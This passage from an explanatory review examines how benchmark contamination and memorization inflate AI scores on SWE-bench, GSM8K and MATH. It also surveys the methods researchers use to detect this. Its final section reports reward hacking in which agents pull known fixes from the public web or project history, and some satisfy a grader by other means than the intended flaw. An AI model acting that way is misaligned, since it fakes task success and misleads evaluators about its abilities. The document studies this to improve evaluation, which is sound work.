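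In the most direct test, they gave models the lines of code just before a passage that the gold patch changes, without the bug report, and asked them to continue the code. They counted a task as compromised if the model reproduced at least one changed passage exactly. On SWE-bench Verified, the share of such tasks ranged from 11.7% for OpenAI's o3-mini to 31.6% for Claude 4 Opus. It rose with each generation of Claude models, starting from 12.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Some of these matches could be good guesses, since a changed passage may be a single line. The researchers did not run this test on newer tasks, which would have shown how often guessing works.

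They did include such a comparison in another test. Ten models received only a bug report and the project's name, and had to name a file that the human fix changed. OpenAI's o3 got 76% right on SWE-bench Verified without seeing any code. A report that mentions file paths or import statements can give the answer away, so the researchers also scored the models on the remaining reports alone. The averages over the ten models, worked out from the published charts, are:

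| Source of the bug reports | All reports | Reports without paths or imports |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 67.0% | 58.5% |
| Other tasks from the original SWE-bench | 63.5% | 56.8% |
| Newer issues from the same 12 projects | 50.0% | 39.0% |
| Seven other popular Python projects | 50.4% | 37.4% |

Liang and colleagues conclude that the models have memorized particular SWE-bench tasks and are also biased toward the benchmark's 12 projects. The first conclusion fits the data better than the second. The models do clearly worse on newer issues from the 12 projects than on old SWE-bench tasks. If familiarity with the projects helped much, the models should have done better on those newer issues than on issues from other projects, but they did not. There is also little sign that the models know the Verified subset better than the rest of SWE-bench, because the gap is under two points once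 the giveaway reports are removed.

Memory of old issues and fixes would explain that drop, but other things could too. Projects add and move files, so a model's knowledge of where things are may be outdated. Newer bugs may also be in more obscure places. And someone who knows Django well could guess from Grosse's report about usernames that the fix belongs in `django/contrib/auth/validators.py`, so naming the right file is not suspicious in itself.

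In a third test, which examines the fix more directly, the researchers deleted the functions that the gold patch changes and asked models to rewrite them from the bug report and the rest of the file. They then measured what share of the model's five-token sequences also appear in the human version. For Claude 4 Opus, the overlap was 34.9% on SWE-bench Verified, 18.2% on newer issues from the same projects and 13.9% on other projects.

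A bug fix usually leaves most of a function unchanged, so a high overlap with the repaired code could come from having seen the broken version. Liang and colleagues therefore compared each answer with both versions. On SWE-bench Verified, the Claude models' answers were closer to the repaired code. On newer issues, the answers of six of the eight models were closer to the broken code, the version they could have seen in training. This is fairly good evidence that the models remember repaired code when they had a chance to see it.

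The models could have seen the fix in any recent copy of Django, however, and none of these tests can distinguish knowing Django from knowing the benchmark. The difference matters when judging whether a developer was careless with test data, but it matters less to anyone reading a score. A model that remembers the fix has an advantage on that task wherever it saw the fix, and it won't have that advantage on a bug that nobody has fixed yet.

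### OpenAI's questioning of three models

Tests with one fixed prompt can miss memories that another prompt would bring out. OpenAI tried to deal with this in February 2026 by having one model question others. The three models under examination were GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. For each task in SWE-bench Verified, the procedure was:

1. GPT-5, as the questioner, received the task's ID, description, gold patch and tests.
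2. It questioned each model over 15 turns. It could change the instructions and the question, and could also write the opening words of the model's reply, which makes a refusal less likely.
3. After every turn, a judge model labeled how much new information about the task had appeared and rated the contamination on a scale from "none" to "strong". GPT-5 used the earlier turns to adjust its approach.
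4. For each "strong" case, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not given away too much.
5. OpenAI's staff reviewed the "strong" examples that they published.

OpenAI reports that all three models could reproduce the gold patch or verbatim details of the task description for some tasks. It published one example for each model, and some of these examples are stronger evidence of contamination than others.

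The strongest evidence is Gemini's recall of the Django username fix from the task's ID alone. Its version of the task description was less exact. It attributed the pattern in the human fix to the reporter, Grosse, who had suggested a different one. Gemini seems to have memorized the fix better than the description. That might mean it learned the task from Django's code and pull requests, which the number in the ID also refers to, and not from the benchmark's files.

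GPT-5.2 received the ID of another Django task and part of its title, which says that a login function shouldn't query the database when `username` is `None`. It named the right file and function and wrote the two lines that the human programmer had added, including a password check that the hint doesn't mention. OpenAI describes this as the exact gold patch, but GPT-5.2 called its patch approximate and put the lines in a different place. The programmer put the check after some code that looks for the username under another name, while GPT-5.2 put it before that code, so anyone whose username arrives under the other name could not log in.

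When asked about a change to Astropy, a library for astronomers, Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a two-line comment and the four lines of code below it word for word. The gold patch for that task only deletes those six lines, which had been part of Astropy's public code. The prompt had already explained what the change was meant to stop. A model that had seen only the old version of Astropy could therefore have given the same answer.

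OpenAI does not say how many tasks showed strong recall, so it is unclear how common it is. OpenAI also did not compare the results with bugs fixed after the models' training cutoffs, which would show how often a persistent questioner who has the answer gets a "strong" rating from a model that cannot remember the fix. None of the three models was a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) describes a more gradual version of the test, which reveals a bug report piece by piece and records whether the model recalls the file, the logic of the repair or the patch itself.

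OpenAI also ran its procedure on SWE-bench Pro, a newer and harder benchmark that it now recommends instead. It found some contamination, but the cases were much rarer and less serious, and no model produced a complete gold patch word for word. SWE-bench Pro therefore looks safer, but the models may still have seen its answers, because a model can train on a text without being able to recite it.

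### Comparing repeated answers

An experiment with much smaller models shows how wide that gap can be. It concerns a method called CDD, short for contamination detection via output distribution, which *Generalization or Memorization* (2024) introduced. The idea is that a model will give nearly the same answer every time if it has memorized it. The tester takes one answer at temperature 0, a setting at which the model always picks the most probable token, and then n further answers at a higher temperature, which adds randomness. The measure is the share of random answers that stay close to the first:

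peakedness = (number of random answers within α · l edits of the first answer) / n

An edit inserts, deletes or replaces one token, and l is the length of the longest answer. The tester usually takes 50 random answers, cuts each one off at 100 tokens and sets α to 0.05, so an answer counts as close if it takes at most five edits to turn it into the first one. The original paper reports that CDD did 21.8% to 30.2% better than other detectors.

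Sela (2026), in *No Memorization, No Detection*, tested CDD on models whose training data contained known test problems. Sela fine-tuned three versions of Pythia, an open model, with 70 to 410 million parameters. The fine-tuning data included 1, 5 or 10 copies of some problems from GSM8K, HumanEval or MATH (a set of competition problems), and left out other problems from the same benchmarks to serve as non-members. Sela trained some models by updating all their parameters and others by updating only an adapter, a small set of added parameters, which is a common way to save computing power. The table gives the share of GSM8K problems that each method classified correctly for the largest model, where guessing would get 50%.

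| Trainable parameters | Copies of each problem | CDD | Perplexity | Min-K% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.19% | 1 | 50% | 58% | 60% |
| | 10 | 51% | 78% | 77% |
| 5.9% | 1 | 50% | 75% | 74% |
| | 10 | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| All | 1 | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| | 10 | 96% | 100% | 100% |

Across three benchmarks, CDD got more than 55% right in 7 of 27 conditions, compared with 26 for perplexity and 25 for Min-K%. CDD failed in every condition with a single copy, even though the model went through the data three times. On one contaminated problem, the model with the smallest adapter had trained on ten copies and picked up the style of GSM8K's solutions, but it wrote a different answer each time, while the fully trained model kept writing the same one.

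So a lack of recall is weak evidence that a model never saw a problem. Failure to extract a gold patch is weak evidence too, because extraction also depends on memorized text. The figures for perplexity and Min-K% are probably slightly too high. Sela picked the best threshold for each method on the same problems used to score it, so results slightly above 50% could be luck. The models were also tiny by current standards, and larger ones memorize more readily, so CDD may do better on them.

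Sela's models learned only by predicting text. Developers of leading models add reinforcement learning, in which the model tries problems and is rewarded for good answers. This can make a model's answers more alike even on problems it has never seen, so a threshold that works for models trained only to predict text could wrongly flag these models as contaminated.

Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Verification*, applied a similar idea to SWE-bench Verified. Claude Opus 4.6 tried each of nine tasks five times, in separate sessions with no shared history, at temperature 0. Answers can vary slightly even at that setting because of how the hardware runs the model. Song combined three measurements into a contamination score:

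score = 0.5 · g + 0.3 · (1 − d) + 0.2 · (1 − s)

Here g is the average similarity between the model's patches and the gold patch, d is how much the five patches differ from each other, and s is the standard deviation of the similarity to the gold patch. On the Django username task, all five patches were identical and g was 0.911, so the score was 0.5 · 0.911 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.956. A scikit-learn task with varied answers scored 0.406. Song treats scores of 0.6 and above as a sign of contamination.

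Three of the nine tasks came from OpenAI's published examples. The two Django tasks among them got the highest scores of all. On both, the model wrote its patches without any analysis, and all ten passed the tests although it had not looked at the project's code. The third task, from Astropy, scored only 0.509, with five different solutions. Song calls the earlier suspicion about it a false positive. But OpenAI had asked an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, to recall the code, while Song asked for a solution, so both results can be right. The Astropy result also fits the possibility that the older model had remembered the code before the fix but not the fix itself.

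A third task scored above the threshold, at 0.641. The model gave nearly the same patch five times, but it was not the gold patch and it failed. Song suggests that the model memorized someone else's solution, but the model might also produce this patch by default, without having memorized it.

Song reports a perfect separation between contaminated and clean tasks, with a p-value of 0.012. However, the groups depend partly on the scores. After seeing the results, Song moved the Astropy task from OpenAI's example out of the contaminated group and moved the task with the repeated wrong patch into it. With the original groups, the same calculation gives a p-value of about 0.048. The sample is also very small, with nine tasks and one model, as Song acknowledges.

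On some tasks, a model could give identical answers without contamination. The username bug takes a tiny edit, and the bug report nearly states the fix, so a good programmer might also write the same patch five times. Short answers also leave less room for variation. The model's answers to the two Django tasks were about 150 and 260 tokens long, while those for the tasks that Song classed as clean averaged more than 1,000. The method would be more convincing with a control group of easy bugs that appeared after the model's training cutoff.

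### When solutions overlap with the reference

The methods so far test for recall under special conditions. Testers can also compare the solutions agents write in an ordinary run with the human-written ones.

Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026), in *SWE Atlas*, did so for a benchmark from the data company Scale AI. Some of its tasks ask an agent to reorganize code without changing what it does, and others to write tests. The tasks come from public projects, but experts wrote the instructions from scratch. The researchers compared the lines that each passing solution adds with those in the gold patch, using Jaccard similarity:

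similarity = (lines in both patches) / (lines in at least one of them)

Copied patches would score close to 1. For reorganizing code, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 0.51 and GPT-5.4 averaged 0.35. For writing tests, the average was between 0.08 and 0.11. Raghavendra and colleagues therefore see no clear evidence of memorized solutions, but they add that this does not rule out contamination.

The low similarity scores for test-writing tasks are convincing evidence against copying. The scores for reorganizing code are harder to interpret. The paper takes them to mean that a solution shares a third to a half of its lines with the gold patch, but Jaccard similarity understates the shared portion. If two patches have 100 lines each and share 67, the similarity is 67 / 133, or about 0.50, so a score of 0.51 means that about two thirds of the lines match. Even that much overlap need not come from memorization,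 because much of the work is moving existing lines, and most of the tasks specify how other code must be able to call the result. An average could also hide a few copied patches among many original ones.

Newer models copy more in at least one setting. Ding, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *E2E-SWE*, present 186 tasks in which an agent has to build a complete program from a written specification, starting from an empty folder and without internet access. Each task is based on a public project, which serves as the reference. To look for memorization, the researchers split all code into overlapping runs of 12 tokens and computed what they call 12-gram containment:

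containment = (12-token runs in the model's code that also appear in the reference) / (all 12-token runs in the model's code)

| Model | Highest containment on any task | Tasks above 50% | Tasks above 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 98.4% | 30 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.8% | 25 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.5% | 24 | 8 |
| Kimi K3 | 94.5% | 4 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91.9% | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 0 | 0 |
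| GPT-5.6 Sol | 14.4% | 0 | 0 |

Six other models also had no task above 50%. Two programmers working from the same specification will share some phrases, but a program that consists almost entirely of runs from the reference is very hard to explain without memorization. SWE Atlas found little sign of copying by Claude Opus 4.6, and the model did not copy much here either, so that finding may not hold for its successors.

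Models did not always score higher on the tasks where they had copied heavily. Ding and colleagues compared pass rates on tasks above and below 50% containment for the three models with the most copying. On the tasks above 50%, the pass rate was 0.6 points lower for Fable 5, 9.6 points higher for Opus 5 and 5.3 points higher for Opus 4.8.

Part of the reason may be that containment measures how much of the model's code comes from the reference, not how much of the reference the model reproduced. If a model writes 1,000 runs and 900 of them match a reference with 10,000 runs, containment is 90%, even though nine tenths or more of the reference could be missing. The models generally wrote much less code than the human developers. An agent must also pass every hidden test, so one forgotten feature is enough to fail.

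The comparison also does not rule out that memory helped. With about 25 tasks in the heavy-overlap group and a pass rate near two thirds, chance would typically shift the group's result by around nine points, which is as large as the biggest difference found. The two groups may also differ in difficulty. If models remember large, well-known projects best and those are the hardest to rebuild, memory could have raised their pass rate considerably and still left it level with the rest. To measure how much memory helped a model, a tester would need to know how the model does on the same tasks without it.

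## Do scores fall when familiar problems are altered or replaced?

A tester can make a model's memory of a benchmark less useful by altering the problems, for example by changing names and numbers, or by writing new problems of the same kind. If the new version is as hard as the old one and the score still falls, familiarity with the original problems probably raised the old score.

The obvious objection is that the new version might simply be harder. Rewriting can introduce clumsy wording, larger numbers or outright mistakes. To check for this, the tester can make the same changes to problems that the model cannot have seen, such as ones published after its training cutoff, and then subtract:

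effect of familiarity = (drop on problems the model may have seen) − (drop on problems it cannot have seen)

Suppose rewriting lowers a model's score by 12 points on old problems and by 5 points on new ones. About 5 of the 12 points then come from added difficulty and the other 7 from lost familiarity. This assumes that rewriting makes both groups harder by the same amount, which is more believable if the original problems in the two groups are similar.

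### Disguising a software project

*Schrödinger's Code Repository* introduced SchrodingerRepo in September 2026, applying this idea to SWE-bench Verified. The researchers first ran their staged recall test, which reveals the bug report piece by piece, and had people judge the answers. Every model showed some recall on more than 65% of tasks and recalled part of the patch or the tests on more than 18%. The 18% figure is more convincing because the 65% figure includes tasks where the model only named the right file or function.

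SchrodingerRepo then disguises each task at four levels:

1. One language model rewrites the bug report, and another checks that nothing essential is missing.
2. The software renames the project's own folders, files, classes and functions. For example, Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`, and other names containing `Query` would then get `Ledger` too. The code itself keeps its old names, and a translator converts everything the agent reads and writes.
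3. The software shuffles the order of functions and classes in the files that the gold patch changes.
4. A language model rewrites the code around the bug so that it looks different but behaves the same, bug included.

For the last two levels, the researchers ran the benchmark's tests and kept only versions where the bug was still present and everything else still worked. They disguised each task in three different ways and averaged the results. The table shows the percentage of tasks passed, and how many more actions (such as running a command) the agent took when the task was fully disguised.

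| Model | Original | Report reworded | Names changed | Code reordered | Code rewritten | All four | Extra actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6 | 44.6 | 37.2 | 43.0 | 43.4 | 36.2 | 62% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8 | 46.8 | 40.4 | 43.4 | 44.6 | 35.6 | 76% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8 | 70.8 | 66.8 | 72.0 | 70.0 | 66.8 | 116% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7 | – | – | – | – | 42.3 | 81% |

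The drops range from 6.0 to 14.4 points. The largest is Gemini's, but the researchers tested Gemini only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of recall, so its result is not comparable with the others.

Changing the names caused most of the drop in scores, while rewording the bug report made little or no difference. The models' advantage therefore seems to come from familiarity with the projects' code rather than with the benchmark's text. This fits OpenAI's finding that Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the Django username fix more exactly than the task description.

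In one Django task, the bug is that Django overwrites a user-defined method, `get_FOO_display()`. In the original project, the agent searched for display methods under `django/db/models/`, found the faulty code at once and finished in 37 actions. In the disguised project, where the same file was in `working_repository/storage_engine/object_models/entries/`, the agent needed 217 actions to produce the same patch. The researchers broke down the extra actions for two models, and for both, more than 80% went into exploring the project instead of editing or testing.

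The new names could make tasks harder even for a model that had never seen the originals. `LedgerSuite`, for example, is a poor name for a set of database queries. As a control, the researchers applied the full disguise to 110 tasks from the refreshed test SWE-rebench that were newer than GPT-5.4-mini. The model passed 17.27% of them with or without the disguise. With it, the model took 8% more actions and read 22% more text, compared with increases of 76% and 255% on SWE-bench Verified. The formula above then gives a familiarity effect of (46.8 − 35.6) − (17.3 − 17.3) = 11.2 points.

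The unchanged pass rate is weaker evidence than it looks, because it represents only 19 passes out of 110 tasks (17.27%). On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.4-mini passed about a quarter fewer tasks when they were disguised. A similar drop from 19 would be about five tasks, which is small enough that it could be masked by chance. The difference in effort is more persuasive, because the agent should have struggled about as much on the new tasks if the new names were confusing in themselves. The researchers also report that the extra effort was greater in older, widely used projects, which models are more likely to know.

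The drop of 6 to 14 points may not come entirely from the loss of memorized answers, because the disguise also hides general knowledge of Django that is useful to anyone who works on it. The researchers also asked the models how three other projects work, where there was no bug fix to remember. GPT-5.4-mini's average score still fell from 70.4 to 65.7, while DeepSeek's barely changed. This suggests that the drop is better read as a warning that models may do worse on unfamiliar code. A company with a private codebase can expect familiarity to help them less than it does on SWE-bench.

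The results may also not hold for the leading models. Three of the four models are small, cheap versions, and GPT-5.1 was no longer OpenAI's best model. DeepSeek had the highest score and, of the three models that took the whole benchmark, the smallest drop, apparently because it explored more. Stronger models might also make up for lost familiarity by exploring more. But they may depend more on familiarity, since Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 reproduced far more existing code in E2E-SWE than older models did.

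### New and altered school math problems

Math researchers ran tests like these earlier. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, replaced the whole of GSM8K's test set with 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k. People wrote them without help from language models. The researchers matched the old problems' number of steps and size of answers, then checked in three ways that the new set was no harder:

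- They showed people four old problems and one new one. People picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, when guessing would get 20%.
- In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems or 4.1 old ones.
- Two models with training data from before GSM8K did about equally well on both sets. Both are poor at math, however, so there was little room for a gap.

The worst-affected models scored 8 points lower on the new problems than on the familiar ones. Most versions of the Phi and Mistral models scored lower, while the leading models of the time, including GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, showed little or no drop. Even the affected models had real ability. Phi-2, for example, scored 6 points lower but still solved more than half of the new problems.

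A model may have seen the test even if its score does not drop. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and it seems unlikely that the company cleaned the training data for that model alone. Zhang and colleagues think a strong enough model learns to solve such problems whether or not it has seen them. Across models, the probability a model gave to GSM8K's text correlated at only 0.36 with the size of its gap. The Llemma models had seen a few of the test problems but showed almost no gap.

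In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and filled each one with 50 sets of names and numbers, giving 5,000 variants. Phi-2's score fell from 53.0% to 41.4%, and the score of Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model, fell from 87.0% to 79.1%. GPT-4o's score barely changed, from 95.0% to 94.9%, and that of OpenAI's o1-mini rose from 93.0% to 94.5%. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. The researchers suggested that language models imitate solution steps from their training data rather than reason logically.

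The results did not fully support that conclusion. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, published in ICLR Blogposts, challenged the statistics, and Mirzadeh and colleagues concede in an appendix that their results are not significant under the critics' assumptions. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) reran the test on 20 of the open models, using a method that allows for some templates being harder than others, and found a significant change in only eight.

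Długosz and colleagues also found that the variants contained larger numbers than the originals. When they adjusted for this, the change in score was no longer significant for four of the eight models. Some models were therefore failing because of the arithmetic rather than because the problems were unfamiliar. For two others, Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B, the researchers found no explanation except patterns learned from the training data.

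GSM-Symbolic also added details to problems that should not affect the answer, which produced its best-known result. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average." The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and got 185. With such details added, GPT-4o's score fell to 63.1% and Phi-3-mini's to 18.0%.

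*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* reports a March 2026 rerun with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple, where most of the original team worked, had not released the altered problems, so Opus wrote 945 new ones. Scores fell almost as much on these as in 2024. But many of the added details could reasonably change the answer, such as a note that three of a basketball player's baskets were later "confirmed as 2-pointers instead of 3-pointers". GPT-5.5 judged only 117 of the details irrelevant, and on those problems the drop was 0 to 2 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

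This filter could hide some real failures, because a detail that misleads one model may also mislead the model doing the filtering. But GPT-4o was in both tests, so better models cannot fully explain why the drop disappeared. Unclear questions probably account for much of the 2024 result.

### Altered competition problems

*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) alters 279 of the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark in two ways. The simple version changes the answer but not the method, usually by changing the numbers. The hard version makes a small edit so that the original method no longer works.

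MATH has training problems, which developers may use, and test problems, which they should not. Huang's team altered both kinds, so their results contain a control. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the originals and the simple versions, with averages calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Training problems, original | Training problems, altered | Test problems, original | Test problems, altered |
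|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 93.9 | 93.3 | 94.8 | 97.4 |
| GPT-4o | 68.9 | 61.0 | 64.3 | 63.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.8 | 57.3 | 67.0 | 60.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.1 | 35.4 | 24.3 | 26.1 |
| MetaMath 13B | 32.3 | 7.3 | 5.2 | 7.8 |
| Average of all 18 models | 55.9 | 51.7 | 51.2 | 51.1 |

MetaMath lost more than three quarters of its score on the training problems when the numbers changed, but nothing on the test problems. It had evidently memorized many of the training problems. Across all 18 models, the average drop was about 4 points on training problems and close to zero on test problems, so the simple changes did not make problems noticeably harder. The results also suggest that memorized test answers added little to these models' scores, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost 7 points on the 115 test problems.

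Every model did worse on the hard versions. For example, o1-mini fell from 94.3% on the originals to 78.5%. The hard versions were designed to be more difficult, so the drop does not measure memorization. *RIDE* (2025) has the same limitation because it deliberately made the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME harder. Claude Opus 4.1 answered 16 of the originals correctly and 11 of the harder versions.

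A model can fail an altered problem by falling back on the original. One problem asks for the probability that three people chosen at random from a round table of ten are sitting in a row. There are 10 such groups out of 120, so the answer is 1/12. The hard version picks a first, second and third speaker, and asks for the probability that the first and second sit together and so do the second and third. The second speaker must now be in the middle, which leaves 20 arrangements out of 720, or 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got this wrong in half of 20 attempts, and in 30% of those failures it fell back on the original problem.

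Huang and colleagues examined 20 wrong answers and attributed 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude's to memorized methods, though these are rough estimates from a small sample. People also make this kind of mistake after long practice on one type of problem.

### Giving the model half a problem

A partial-prompt test keeps a problem's familiar wording but removes information that the model needs to solve it. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, used this test on Qwen2.5, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. They gave Qwen2.5-7B the words "For how many positive integers n > 1 is" and let it continue. It completed the question exactly as it appears in MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH: "it true that 2^24 is a perfect nth power?" It then gave the correct answer, 7. Given the same words, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B made up a different question.

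The table shows how often each model reproduced the rest of a problem word for word from its first 60%.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC, a US school competition | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5's ability to complete the problems disappears on the last two sets, which are newer than the model. This is very strong evidence that it trained on the older ones. It also answered 53.6% of the shortened MATH-500 problems correctly, compared with 2.0% on LiveMathBench. The 53.6% may overstate how much of its normal score comes from memory, because a model that has memorized only the question can fill in the missing part and then solve the problem.

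Contamination also affected research on training methods. Others had found that Qwen's math scores improved after reinforcement learning with random rewards, which should teach a model nothing. Wu and colleagues got the same result for Qwen on MATH-500, but Llama did not improve. They then generated new arithmetic problems, on which Qwen improved steadily only when trained with correct rewards. They concluded that the random rewards had mainly helped Qwen retrieve memorized answers.

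Part of the apparent gain on MATH-500 came from the model getting used to the test's chat format, which it had handled badly before training. Long arithmetic expressions are also very different from competition problems, so newer competition problems would have made a better control. But the partial-prompt results do not depend on this experiment, and the researchers report similar results for the later Qwen3 models.

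### Leading models, and code compared with math

Studies of stronger models mostly find small drops on altered math problems. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found that scores fell between original and altered olympiad problems by 1.8 points for Claude Sonnet 4, 1.9 for Grok 4, 2.8 for o3, and 3.5 for both Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini. In *MathRobust-LV* (2025), which tests reworded problems, GPT-5 lost less than 1%, two Claude models lost about 3%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved slightly. Some of these losses may come from harder wording.

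Much larger drops can have causes other than memorization. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) rearranges the text of AIME problems in 13 unusual ways. Scores fell by an average of 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by 52% for Claude Opus 4.6, about as much as for some small open models. This kind of test mostly measures whether a model can read scrambled text, so a model with no memory of the AIME could do just as badly.

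*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) lists a problem that GPT-5.2 solved every time in its original wording but only 60% of the time after rewording. This is one of a few examples chosen to show that such failures exist, so it can't be used to estimate how common they are.

*Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) uses a rule that can exaggerate how often a model's success is "spurious". It starts with problems that the model always solves, tries up to seven kinds of change, and applies that label if accuracy falls by at least 25 points on any of them. If a model solved every version of a problem 90% of the time and got ten attempts at each, it would have about a 40% chance of scoring 70% or less on at least one of seven versions through bad luck alone.

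In math, small models generally lose more than leading ones. On GSM8K, this is partly because the leading models solve nearly every problem, so familiarity can add little to their scores. The olympiad results are more informative because those models' scores could have fallen much further but dropped by less than 4 points.

The effect looks larger in code, where the three models that took all of SWE-bench Verified lost 6.0 to 11.2 points. But the comparison is rough, because renaming a whole software project is a much bigger change than putting new numbers in a short math problem, and the coding study did not include the strongest models. The difference could plausibly be real, since a math problem usually contains everything needed to solve it, while a coding agent has to find the right place among many files, so knowing the project saves a lot of work.

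We don't yet know whether leading coding models depend on familiarity as much as these smaller ones. The code for SchrodingerRepo is public, so a developer could answer this for its own model by reporting the score on the disguised version next to the usual one. The comparison would be best with a larger set of new tasks as a control, with enough passes to reveal a drop.

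## How do AI agents pass tests without solving the problem?

An agent that hasn't memorized an answer may still be able to find it during the test. It may also be able to make the grader report a pass without having an answer. Sometimes the people submitting a score give their agent help that the rules forbid. All three look the same as an honest pass on a leaderboard.

The Terminal-Bench team, which runs a public benchmark of command-line tasks, uses "reward hacking" only for loopholes that the model itself exploits. It calls it cheating when a submitter alters the benchmark to an agent's advantage or gives the agent information about specific tasks. The team gives a reward-hacked run a score of zero, but removes the whole submission for cheating.

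Many researchers and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) use "cheating" for both. CAISI's *Background* (2025) defines cheating by what the evaluator intended, not by whether the model broke a rule or should have known better, so an agent that looks up a known fix online is cheating even if nobody told it not to. A programmer with the same bug would be right to look, but the score is supposed to measure how well the agent repairs bugs that nobody has fixed yet.

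### Finding the answer during the test

The fix for every task in SWE-bench and related benchmarks is public on GitHub and in newer releases of the software, and it is often in the agent's own copy of the project history too. Runtime leakage can therefore affect even a model trained before the bug was reported.

In 2025, CAISI had AI models search the transcripts (step-by-step records) of its own past evaluations for such cases, and staff checked every one that led to a pass. Lookups that led to a pass were rare. On 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks, with one run per model, o3 used a newer version of the code on two tasks, and the review found no such cases for the other four models. On the 40 security puzzles in the Cybench benchmark, GPT-5 found a published answer three times and o3 once. CAISI warns that its review may have missed some cases.

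Newer models look up answers far more often. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain, June 2026) reports an audit by Cursor, which makes AI coding tools. An auditor model read 731 transcripts of Claude Opus 4.8 working on SWE-bench Pro, without knowing which runs had passed. It judged that in 63% of the successful runs, the agent had retrieved the known fix instead of working it out. In 57% of all runs, the agent found the merged change or the repaired file on the public web, and in 9% it found the fix in the project's history.

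In one run on another benchmark, the agent tried to reproduce a 2019 bug in the program jq, using the copy already installed on the test machine. That copy was newer than the fix, so the bug did not appear. The agent concluded that someone had already fixed the bug and turned to searching for the fix.

Cursor then removed the history, blocked the web except for approved sources of software packages, and ran the tests again. The table shows the percentage of tasks passed with and without access to the history and the wider web. SWE-bench Multilingual has 300 tasks in nine programming languages, and Composer is Cursor's own model.

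| Model | SWE-bench Pro, open | SWE-bench Pro, sealed | Multilingual, open | Multilingual, sealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1 | 73.0 | 91.2 | 82.0 |
| Composer 2.5 | 74.7 | 54.0 | 79.2 | 71.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | – | – | 77.8 | 74.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | – | 76.3 | 76.1 |

Access changed the ranking as well as the scores. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2.5 was about three points ahead of Opus 4.6 with access and more than four points behind without it. On SWE-bench Pro, Opus 4.6 lost less than a point without access. Cursor has a commercial interest here because it promotes its private benchmark as an alternative, but its own model had the largest drop in the study.

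Opus 4.8 scored 87.1% with web access and 73.0% when it could not look anything up. This 14.1-point drop is a better estimate of how much access raised the score than the 63% of passes that involved a lookup. Removing all those passes would leave a score of about 32%, well below 73.0%, so the model evidently could have passed most of those tasks without the lookup, though some of the 73.0% may come from memory. The 14.1-point estimate might be slightly too high, because the sealed environment also blocks legitimate uses of the web, such as reading documentation.

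The same distinction helps with IQuest-Coder-V1, an open coding model whose developers claimed 81.4% on SWE-bench Verified. The model had been reading fixes in the project history, and its corrected score was 76.2%. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model got roughly a quarter of its correct answers this way. Other accounts give 24.4% of all runs, which fits the arithmetic better. Exactly 122 of the benchmark's 500 tasks would be 24.4%, but no whole number of the 407 tasks the model originally passed rounds to that percentage.

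The correction reduced the number of passes by only 26, from 407 to 381. If the model looked at the history in 122 runs, in most of them it either failed anyway, found nothing useful or could have solved the task without help.

During training, agents can also learn to look up answers. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, by Adams, Patankar and Martin, describes a training run at the AI company Poolside. Over one weekend, the model's score on SWE-bench Pro jumped by 20% to about 64%, which would have put it at the top of the leaderboard. Its scores on other benchmarks did not jump, so the staff suspected a loophole. They found that the agent was taking fixes from the project history.

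Some searches may be legitimate. On a graphics task in Terminal-Bench, Poolside's agent found a similar program on another programmer's website and used it as inspiration. Adams and colleagues point out that relating a new problem to a solved one is a key engineering skill, and do not count this as plain cheating.

### Interfering with the grader

An agent can also get credit without solving the problem if it can influence how the grader works. CAISI saw a simple version of this on CVE-Bench, where an agent must use a specific security flaw to cause a certain effect on a server. The grader checked only for the effect. Several models, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4, passed some of the 15 tasks in other ways, such as overloading a server that they were supposed to crash through the flaw.

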